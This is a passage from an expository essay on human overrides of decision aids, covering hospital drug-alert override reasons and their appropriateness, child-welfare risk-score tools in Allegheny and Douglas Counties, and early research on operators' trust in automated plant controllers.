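| Order is urgent | 0.3% | Difference of aim |
| Error in data | 0.1% | Specific disagreement |

In about 45 per cent of the reasons, prescribers accepted that the drugs could interact and promised to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop the other drug. Many of them had to override the alert because they could not take these precautions from its window. Only one organisation let prescribers order a precaution from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. In some systems, they could not even use the window to stop a drug the patient was already taking, so they had to override the alert and remember to stop the drug later. Wright and colleagues recommend adding these actions to the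 window.

Specific disagreement accounts for about a fifth of the reasons, but the category includes some that aren't specific. Prescribers who chose "Evidence regarding alert is inconclusive" disputed a premise that a pharmacist could check. "This alert is NOT useful" doesn't identify a particular objection, and "Clinical Judgement" is closer to vague confidence. The published counts combine all of these, so they don't show how many prescribers had a definite objection.

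"Benefit outweighs risk" fits a difference in aims, since the software checks for harmful combinations while the doctor is trying to treat the whole patient. But the same category includes "No good alternative", which may rest on information the software lacked, such as a safer drug having failed years ago at another hospital. No category covers gut feeling, so a doctor who sensed that a patient would be fine would have had to choose another reason, and we cannot tell from the figures how often that happened.

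Some of the reasons prescribers can give for overriding an alert leave the decision to someone else. One was "Defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, note that pharmacists who review orders often find the recorded reasons ambiguous. Sometimes the alert has reached the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an emergency department alert that fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

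The shares in the table also depend on which organisations required prescribers to give a reason. Two organisations required one for every override, and they supplied three-quarters of all the reasons, with one supplying two-thirds of the total. Elsewhere, prescribers gave a reason for between 8 and 82 per cent of their overrides. Only five organisations offered any option about monitoring or precautions, so that reason's first place in the table partly reflects the options prescribers were given. However, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, also lists monitoring, dose adjustment and earlier tolerance among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts.

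### Whether the overrides were right

Researchers usually judge an override by checking the patient's chart against criteria written for that type of alert. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), for example, Rehr, Wong and colleagues counted the override of an allergy alert as inappropriate if the patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and nobody was deliberately building up the patient's tolerance. Two reviewers applied the criteria separately and agreed 94 per cent of the time. A third settled the remaining cases.

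Nanji and colleagues reviewed charts in two studies, one of outpatients and one of inpatients. In the outpatient study, about 2 million medication orders set off 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6 per cent. The researchers reviewed 600 of the overrides and judged 53 per cent appropriate. They judged 92 per cent of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts but only 12 per cent for alerts about drugs and kidney function, although prescribers overrode the two types at similar rates, 77 and 78 per cent.

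*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers there overrode 73.3 per cent of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60 per cent of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The share was 98 per cent for duplicate drugs and 96.5 per cent for allergies, but 26.4 per cent for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's age and 2.2 per cent for those suggesting one because of kidney function.

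Kidney alerts are not always right, however. A later review of inpatient alerts from 2017 and 2018 found that prescribers had overridden all 37,100 kidney alerts that recommended a different dose. The reviewers judged that only 12.5 per cent of the sampled alerts should have fired and that 90.5 per cent of the overrides were appropriate. A doctor who has learned to distrust one system's kidney alerts could therefore make a serious mistake by distrusting another's.

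An alert that is wrong seven times out of eight reverses the usual standard for overriding a machine. The likelihood ratio needed to justify an override is 0.125/0.875, or one-seventh. If ignoring a correct alert and obeying a wrong one were equally harmful, a prescriber should override every such alert without looking for a reason. But ignoring a correct alert can injure a patient, whereas obeying a wrong one may only mean a slightly weaker dose. If the first mistake does more than seven times as much harm as the second, overriding without a reason does more harm than good. The better solution is for the designer to stop the false alerts.

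Some alerts may be even less reliable. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a Korean study, found that only 7.3 per cent of 382 alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and expected those alerts to be less relevant, so the figure does not apply to all the system's alerts.

Reviewers judge an override appropriate if it meets their criteria, but the patient may still be harmed. Still, Masud and colleagues cite evidence that inappropriate overrides carry a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event, an injury caused by a drug. The choice of criteria can also determine the result. Rehr and colleagues reviewed 15 interaction alerts that intensive care prescribers had dismissed as an "Inaccurate warning" and judged all 15 overrides inappropriate. They counted any risk of harm from the interaction, however rare,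 so almost no interaction alert could qualify as inaccurate. The prescribers may have meant that the risk was acceptable in a unit where staff watch patients closely.

### Explanations that colleagues can read

A typed explanation can include facts that a preset menu doesn't list. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) analysed 560 typed explanations from primary care clinics in Chicago. The clinics were testing alerts meant to reduce opioid prescribing, risky medication in older patients, and unnecessary tests. A clinician who went ahead with an order had to type a justification that colleagues would see in the visit record. If the clinician typed nothing, the software inserted a statement that there was no justification.

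Clinicians typed something in 64 per cent of cases, ranging from 76 per cent for opioid alerts to 21 per cent for alerts about tests. The average entry was about 29 characters long. Many entries gave only a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety", which showed what the drug was for but not why the risk was acceptable. Some added missing context. One clinician wrote that the patient "has tried 4 other therapies", and another mentioned a migraine that had not responded to two types of painkiller. Others described a conversation with the patient, sometimes only with the word "discussed".

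Three physicians rated how appropriate each justification was on a nine-point scale. They had to discuss 70 per cent of them before agreeing on a category, and they rated 65 per cent as uncertain. Because the physicians saw only the short text and not the rest of the chart, the ratings do not show that most of the decisions were doubtful, but a colleague who relied on the justification alone would often have been unable to judge the decision.

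Some of the reasons clinicians entered were still useful to designers. The software could wrongly flag a prostate test for a man with a history of prostate cancer if nobody had added the cancer to his list of diagnoses. When a clinician typed the diagnosis as a justification, the designers could see what was missing from the record. They could also change a rule if the same good reason kept appearing.

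Making justifications public can also change prescribing decisions. The Chicago study cites earlier trials in which this kind of alert reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing. The alert is designed partly to make clinicians worry about what their peers will think. That worry may also make the reasons less informative, because a doctor who expects colleagues to read an explanation has an incentive to write the one that sounds best, even if it isn't what led to the decision.

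### Reasons picked to close a window

People with alert fatigue miss, skim or automatically dismiss alerts after seeing too many that do not matter. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and cancelled it before reading the rest. One compared the process to whack-a-mole. Another said that nobody had explained how to respond correctly, "so you just choose something that makes sense."

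A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may still have taken it in. Some of those interviewed found an alert useful even when they closed it at once, because it reminded them of a risk. Several had become more careful after making a mistake, though one described going back to clicking through alerts after a while without problems. The interviews explain how a meaningless reason can get into the record, but 20 volunteers cannot show how often this happens.

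Staff who must give a reason for overriding an alert may not give a truthful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than 4 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The most common choice, at 43.3 per cent, was "physician approved override", which only restates that someone overrode the alert. In another 37.7 per cent of cases, nobody chose a reason. Staff typed one in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

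Reasons that cannot apply to the alert are the easiest to detect. Half of the 177 reasons offered in Wright and colleagues' study had nothing to do with drug interactions, because many organisations used one menu for every type of alert. Prescribers chose these reasons 84,911 times. Some answered a warning about two drugs with "Patient is NOT pregnant". Counting such answers misses careless choices that happen to sound sensible.

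Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers who overrode an alert with the reason "Will monitor as recommended" then ordered the monitoring. They examined 121 such overrides that reviewers considered otherwise acceptable, looking for the relevant test within a set time, such as three days for the drug methotrexate or two weeks for digoxin. Prescribers had ordered the monitoring in only 43 of the 121 cases, or 35.5 per cent. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so others may follow through more often. A missed test could also mean that the prescriber intended to order it but forgot.

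Claims about the past were better supported in the same study. When prescribers said that a patient had already tolerated the combination, the records showed that enough time had passed to support this in 63 of 78 cases. The abstract, however, says there was no evidence to confirm such claims. The charts also contained a possible reason for 70 of the 80 overrides that prescribers had marked "Other" without typing anything.

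Masud and colleagues found a large gap between the reasons prescribers chose from a menu and the patients' drug records. In 70 per cent of the allergy alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52 per cent the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Yet prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 0.4 per cent of overrides, and none of the nine reasons the study lists mentions earlier tolerance. The most common choice was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although these were allergy alerts. The second most common, at 29.1 per cent, was "Chart Review: No action", which is an odd choice for someone ordering a drug.

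Prescribers' overrides were no more informative than the reasons they chose from the menu. They overrode about 99 per cent of the alerts whether or not the patient had received the drug before, so an override had a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 as evidence that the patient had taken the drug safely. Individual doctors may have had excellent reasons, but nobody could identify them from the record of overrides. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipated the alerts and chose a meaningless reason, such as the default.

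A better rule, based on the drug records, might be to suppress allergy alerts for drugs that patients have taken before, on the assumption that they tolerate them. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of its allergy alerts this way. But an earlier dose does not prove tolerance, since the patient may have had a reaction that nobody recorded. Prescribers may also have given that dose after automatically dismissing an earlier alert, in which case it is evidence only of their habit of dismissing alerts. The researchers call for more work on how to suppress alerts without making patients less safe.

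Records show that clinicians close most alerts in under three seconds, which leaves little time to read an unfamiliar warning and weigh the answers on the menu. A hospital could also shuffle the order of those answers at random. If clinicians still favored the top answer, whichever one it was, its position would be driving their choice, much as it did for the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right.

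Some prescribers choose their override reasons carefully. In Rehr and colleagues' study, only 22 of 493 prescribers ever used "Inaccurate warning", and even the one who used it most chose it for only 39 per cent of overrides, so it was evidently not a default. Reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 allergy overrides with this reason and 21 of the 30 dose overrides. The reason was therefore informative for allergies and doses, but prescribers gave it for only 1 per cent of all overrides in the intensive care units, so relying on it to find bad alerts would have missed most of them.

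### A shared list of reasons

Hospitals that use different menus of override reasons cannot easily compare their results. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) proposed a common list in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*. They worked under a contract with the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, but the list is not the agency's official position. The team gathered reasons from 30 articles and another 150 reasons from six organisations, including three health systems. It then used interviews and a sorting exercise to test and revise its categories.

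The list has six main groups of reasons, divided into 28 narrower ones. A recommendation may not apply to the patient, or it may arrive at the wrong time or in the wrong setting. The recipient may dispute the evidence or worry about the effect on the patient's health. The recommendation may also conflict with the patient's preferences or values, or be impractical. The groups for applicability and evidence mostly contain missing context and specific disagreements, while a conflict with the patient's preferences or values is clearly a difference of aim. None of the six groups covers an unexplained feeling, such as the worry that makes a nurse call for help.

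Unlike earlier lists, it covers patients and the relatives who care for them as well as clinicians. A growing number of systems give advice directly to patients, who may turn it down because of cost, transport or other priorities. Existing software had few options for recording such reasons, so the team drew on research into why patients do not follow medical advice. The team also kept "Patient refuses" separate, as a common but undesirable answer. It leaves out the reason for the refusal, and a refusal over cost calls for a different response from one based on fear of side effects.

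The list was meant for analysing reasons, and its categories are too abstract to show to someone trying to dismiss an alert. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, suggest plainer wording. A clinician could choose "Contraindication" and fill in the drug, procedure or allergy concerned. A patient could choose "Don't know how", and the clinician would then know to explain the advice. Boxwala and colleagues also recommend registering standard codes so that different systems can record the same reason in the same way. They interviewed four people about the wording and say that pilot tests in several health systems are still needed.

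The best evidence that recorded reasons can improve alerts comes from typed comments. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, describe an alert that prompted emergency staff to give patients insulin. Staff kept dismissing it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", and researchers who followed these up found that the software was missing some earlier doses. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers trained a program to pick out important comments and used those comments to find faults in 26 per cent of the alert rules. Designers could use these comments to locate problems because each one stated a specific disagreement.

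Few hospitals have the staff to read every comment. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 in a year, so Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who did not know which summaries came from the model, scored its summaries 3.4 out of 5 for completeness and those by two physicians 2.7. They rated both about equally useful. The study did not change any alerts. A separate programme at Vanderbilt reduced unnecessary alerts by 15 per cent by having clinicians and experts review alerts in detail. Liu and colleagues note that such efforts typically leave the comments out.

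None of these studies tested whether changing alerts in response to recorded reasons reduced harm to patients. Even when a prescriber's reason is correct, the error behind the alert may not be fixed. In Rehr and colleagues' study, one alert fired because someone had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine, which the software matched to the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries behind the alerts that prescribers had called inaccurate during the patient's stay in intensive care. The hospital's previous software had offered prescribers who rejected an allergy the option to remove it from the record immediately.

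## Child-protection workers who know what the records leave out

Prescribers rarely told the software what it had missed, even when they knew, but child-protection workers can often describe in detail what their software leaves out. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a local agency has to decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. Some American agencies give the staff who make this decision a risk score computed mainly from government records of the family's past. The staff can look up much of the same history, but they also have the caller's account of what is happening now. Missing context is therefore one of their main reasons for departing from the score. Researchers have watched them do this, recorded their discussions and measured some of the results.

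### How the Allegheny tool scores a family

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect. These discretionary reports made up 85 per cent of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

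A call screener takes down the allegations, looks up the family's history and runs the tool. For each child in the household, the tool estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child removed from home within two years. It uses records on everyone named in the report, including parents, other children and alleged perpetrators. The records cover earlier reports to the agency, contact with the courts, jail and other county services, and details from the child's birth record. Race is not an input. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

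The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, an investigation is the default, and a supervisor who declines one has to approve the exception and write down the reason. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends against investigating, but staff can override that without special approval. For other scores, the tool makes no recommendation for staff to override. The cut-offs have changed over the years.

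### What the screeners knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the county's office. They watched screeners take 32 calls and asked them to think aloud as they reached a recommendation. Both screeners and supervisors said they decided whether to override a score based mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which it was made.

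In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the calculation included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff saw no other sign of immediate danger, so they overrode the score. Because the tool uses jail records, his imprisonment may even have raised the score. The tool does not factor in how an adult named in a report is related to the child, so it could not give an absent father less weight. The case resembles Meehl's broken leg example because a colleague could check the facts and they clearly bear on the risk.

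Another family had a low score, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit. Staff decided to investigate.

Each earlier report tends to raise a family's score, and parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly. One screener said that enough of these "retaliation reports" will produce a recommendation to investigate, whatever the latest one alleges. During the observations, a few screeners judged that a high score reflected such a dispute, or a caller's misunderstanding of another culture, rather than danger to the child.

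Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. A supervisor can confirm that a father is in jail, but a caller's motives are harder to establish, and a parent with a grudge may still be telling the truth. A screener who has heard many false reports from feuding parents could become too quick to dismiss a true one.

The study did not follow the families to find out whether the overrides were right. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations, whether or not the county investigated. They therefore lacked the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for developing reliable intuition. The missing feedback matters less when the reasoning is plain, as with a jailed father, than when a screener relies on an impression that a caller is lying.

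### Why a list of allegation types was not enough

In 2018, the designers responded to workers' complaints that the score ignored the current report by adding a field for the type of allegation, with options such as "Neglect", "Caregiver Substance Abuse" and "Parent/Child Conflict". This gave the tool some information about the present, but only in broad categories. "Parent/Child Conflict" could mean a shouting match over homework or a child who is afraid to go home. The field also doesn't record who made the allegation, how they know, or whether they have a reason to lie.

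Sometimes the danger lies in a combination of facts. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a report about a single mother of four who was allegedly using drugs and neglecting her children. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, the young children, a recent truancy report and the children's dental problems. One or two of these alone would not have been enough.

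Designers could add a box for visiting relatives and another for custody disputes. But to decide how much weight to give each box, they would need many past cases in which staff had filled it in, and the next unusual case would depend on something else. One screener suggested a more flexible solution, letting staff remove items from the calculation and see the resulting score. Some staff already did something similar by running the tool with and without a particular family member. If the software recorded each exclusion and the reason for it, such as "in jail, no contact", a supervisor could check the claim, and designers could look for recurring exclusions.

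The county deliberately told staff little about how the tool worked, because the designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. As a result, workers could not be sure what the score left out. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then watched a score rise after adding new allegations of drug use and neglect. Others believed that larger families always scored higher, although the number of children had a negative weight. If a worker overrides the score to account for an allegation that has already raised it, the override feels like a correction for missing context but counts the same fact twice.

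### Removal within two years and safety today

Some disagreements would remain even if the tool had every relevant fact. It predicts removal from home over the next two years, whereas staff mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the caregiver was drunk or on drugs, and whether the child had been left alone. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school. The family's long history with county services could produce a high score, but truancy did not put a 15-year-old in danger.

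In a clearer case that Cheng and colleagues observed, a judge had told the agency to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had been reported many times before and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave it a score of 20. The screener wanted to decline the case because the child was not living at home, so investigating the home would serve no purpose. Even if the prediction was accurate, the screener had a good reason to override it.

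The designers chose a long-term target because they hoped it would make staff consider dangers they might overlook while concentrating on the present. Some staff accepted the idea but did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with their own judgement of immediate safety, and more training might have helped them. Others disagreed with this aim and thought a forecast of removal should play no part in the decision.

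Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm. Screeners pointed out that a child may enter foster care after refusing to go home, without any abuse, while many children who suffer neglect stay with their families. One added that an investigation makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child. The first version of the tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, but a later report can concern something unrelated, and the designers dropped that target in 2018. Still, Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that the long-term score is relevant to safety, because children with higher scores also have higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries.

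### Agreement under pressure

The number of overrides understates how often staff disagreed with the tool. Supervisors and screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team discussed override rates at monthly meetings. Nobody had given them a limit, but they felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they occasionally went along with a high score against their own judgement. They also felt pressure in the other direction from caseworkers, who complained about investigating families without an obvious problem. One supervisor declined a case with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

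Supervisors had to explain in writing why they overrode a high score, and these explanations could have been a good source of missing context. The designers wanted the requirement to make staff reflect and to collect feedback about possible errors. Staff found it tedious and often got no reply. One said that the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Several had stopped offering feedback. Staff believed that the people reading their feedback had already made up their minds, whereas in the hospitals nobody had time to read all the comments.

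Staff also misjudged how much they relied on the tool. One screener said a score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers later watched the same screener switch from declining a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the level that makes an investigation the default.

### What teams said in Douglas County

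In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the meetings where caseworkers made their decisions, rather than interviews, which depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Douglas County in Colorado had introduced a similar tool, which drew on 460 items of information about a family's past but nothing from the current report. Teams of caseworkers reviewed the family's history, read the report and discussed what to do. Those with access to the tool then looked at the score before making a final decision. The transcripts cover 41 meetings and 207 reports, and the teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

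Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number", and another described mid-range scores as useless. The screen showed what percentage of children with each score would probably enter foster care within two years. This was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. A team could have settled on a percentage that justified an investigation, but the researchers never heard one discuss the percentages.

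Caseworkers accepted scores that agreed with the team's decision. They looked for something wrong with scores that didn't, and usually kept their decision. They often argued that the tool relied too heavily on a family's history. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns. Caseworkers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to some risk factors, especially alcohol. Parents' drinking was common and did not justify an investigation by itself, but driving a child while drunk did.

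Other justifications relied on relevant facts that the tool lacked and a colleague could have checked. Caseworkers defended four decisions not to investigate by pointing out that the family was already seeing a social worker or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, they suggested that old allegations against a biological parent had inflated the score, although the child did not stay overnight with that parent and was temporarily living with a new step-parent.

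But the way the teams used such arguments gives reason for doubt. The researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision, even though the tool lacked the current report in those cases too. Caseworkers who were really using missing context to judge the score would sometimes have said that a score they agreed with was right by luck. The teams had also reached a provisional decision before they saw the score, so at least some of their criticisms probably explained a choice they had already made. Some guesses about the tool were also wrong. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the Douglas tool did not use them.

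Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, both times by prompting the team to look again at what it already knew. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had declined a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

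In a statistical model, the scores had no significant link to the teams' decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. Within the usual margin of error, the odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so teams may have treated it differently once they were used to it.

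The transcripts came from a trial that randomised which teams could see the score. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to decline low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that discussions were also slightly shorter. The trial could not establish whether children were safer, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. The researchers had also assigned access by team and day, so a family first discussed without the score could come back to a team that had it.

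### A fault that tested the overrides

A fault in the Allegheny software accidentally tested whether child-protection staff would notice false scores, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose. For more than a year after the tool's introduction, some database queries wrongly returned zero, as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. The analysis covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

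Staff often caught scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. If a case should have carried the mandatory flag, staff investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less good at catching false alarms. They overrode the tool and did not investigate in 34 per cent of all the cases it flagged as mandatory, and in 43 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. An override was therefore only weak evidence that a flag was wrong. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some justified overrides, but staff still rejected about a third of the flags.

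The outcomes of the investigations support the decisions to investigate. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators never see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), so the tool cannot have influenced them directly. But they may have known the same family history as the screeners, so their agreement is not a fully independent check.

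This evidence mostly shows that workers can do better than a faulty score by using the records, though it is often taken to show that they can supply what an algorithm lacks. The fault affected information that staff could still look up correctly in the county's database, so they could do better than the displayed score without knowing about a jailed father or a visiting relative. They could even have done so without noticing the error, by judging the case from the records, as they had before the tool existed, and giving the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that this earlier experience helped, and ask whether staff trained with the tool would do as well. When Kawakami and colleagues visited in 2021, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it.

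### Race, accuracy and the effect of overriding often

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed that every case with a corrected score of 15 or more would then have led to an investigation. The table shows the percentages of Black and white children whose cases led to an investigation, excluding reports on which staff had no choice.

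| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (August 2016 to May 2018, hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Cheng and colleagues credit the staff with reducing the gap from 20 points to 9. Some screeners said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported to the agency. Others said they did not consider race but distrusted high scores that seemed to come from a family's use of public services, which is more common among Black families in the county.

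But a smaller gap does not prove that these reasons were good. The published counts imply that staff rejected about 31 per cent of the tool's hypothetical decisions to investigate Black children and 35 per cent of those to investigate white children. They rejected about 45 per cent of its decisions not to investigate Black children and 40 per cent of those for white children. The differences by race were small and were towards investigating Black children. If staff had overridden the tool at random, at the same overall rates for both races, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5. Overriding a tool this often narrows a gap between groups even if the overrides contain no information about the children.

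The tool was more accurate than the staff by the measure that Cheng and colleagues used. They counted an investigation as correct if the child left home within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The tool alone would have been right in 51.0 per cent of cases, while the staff were right in 46.5 per cent. The measure favours the tool because it uses outcomes close to those that the tool predicts. If a screener correctly sends help to a hungry child, the decision still counts as wrong if the child stays at home and nobody reports the child again.

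Staff decisions also affect the outcomes. If staff decline a case that they would have investigated on the tool's recommendation, the child is less likely to enter foster care but perhaps more likely to be the subject of another report. Nobody can observe what would have happened after the opposite decision. The accuracy figures are therefore a reason to doubt that overrides improved predictions of removal, but we can't tell from them whether the overrides protected children.

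### When the tool corrects the staff

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether introducing the tool changed the racial gap that staff had produced on their own. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after its introduction in August 2016. Beforehand, a report involving a Black child was 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one involving only white children. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in risk, but a gap of 6 points remained between reports with the same score. Afterward, the overall gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

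These results are compatible with the table. The tool could have produced a larger gap than the staff if it had made every decision, but still have reduced the gap by changing some of the staff's decisions. The two studies do support different views of whether the staff or the tool narrowed the gap. If staff had narrowed it mainly by using their discretion, the improvement should have appeared where they had the most discretion. Rittenhouse and colleagues found it mainly among high-risk reports, where the tool made an investigation the default and an override required approval. The default probably made staff treat high-risk Black and white families more alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues had also found that investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both races after the tool was introduced, and slightly more for white children.

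The evidence that the tool caused the change is good but not conclusive. Other policies could have changed around the same time, although the earlier trends for Black and white families were similar. For removals, the researchers could also compare the results with abuse reports, which the county had to investigate with or without the tool. Two of the three researchers lead the research programme behind this family of tools, so an independent replication would be valuable. The researchers also found fewer mistakes for both Black and white children, but they defined a mistake by whether a removal followed, which many screeners considered a poor measure of harm.

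### A trial that measured injuries

Grimon and Mills avoided that problem by using hospital records. They ran a randomised trial in another large Colorado county, where teams could see scores for only some families. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Children in families assigned to the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of possible maltreatment also improved, though the improvement was barely statistically significant. The teams did not investigate more families overall, so they must have made better choices about which ones to investigate.

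They did not do this by following the score, since access to it did not increase investigations of the children with the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest teams with the score paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past, leaving them more time to consider what the current allegation meant given that past. The teams may also have considered whether a visit would help, since a child can be at high risk and gain nothing from another investigation.

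Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, and that a rule forcing them to investigate every high-scoring family would not have helped. This is the best evidence that discretion benefited children, but it is indirect. The law did not allow the researchers to let the tool decide by itself, so they estimated how it would have performed. The trial also tested the effect of access to a score, not of individual overrides, so a team could have made many bad overrides and still improved on average.

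The teams in this trial had a clearer idea of what they could add than the screeners in Allegheny County did. They knew what information went into the score and that none of it came from the current report. Their training included examples of when to depart from the score. State law required an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child had no history and a low score. Teams were also taught not to investigate an allegation that did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child had a long history and a high score.

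## Plant operators and a warship's crew who trusted themselves over the machine

The caseworkers in Colorado could usually name something about a family that the score had left out. Other people override a machine only because they believe they do the job better. This confidence is hard to find in workplace records because few people would write it down as their reason. Researchers have therefore studied it mostly in laboratories, where they can ask people how much they trust the machine and themselves, and then see which they rely on.

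### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

Lee and See's research review, *Trust in automation* (2004), mentions paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied the same choice with a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant. Operators ran two pumps and a heater, and could leave each on automatic or control it by hand.

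*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first experiment. Operators completed 60 runs over three days, ten of them for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each run. Lee and Moray had programmed a pump to respond inaccurately on runs 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

In later experiments, operators also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that the two ratings together matched how operators divided the work. Lee and Moray published the findings in an article with the same title in 1994. Operators tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher:

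preference for automatic control = trust in the controller − confidence in manual control

Lee's statistical model accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The model included each operator's general leaning for or against automation as well as the ratings, so the ratings alone don't explain all of that variation. Gao and Lee (2006) write in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that use also depended on what the operator had been doing before.

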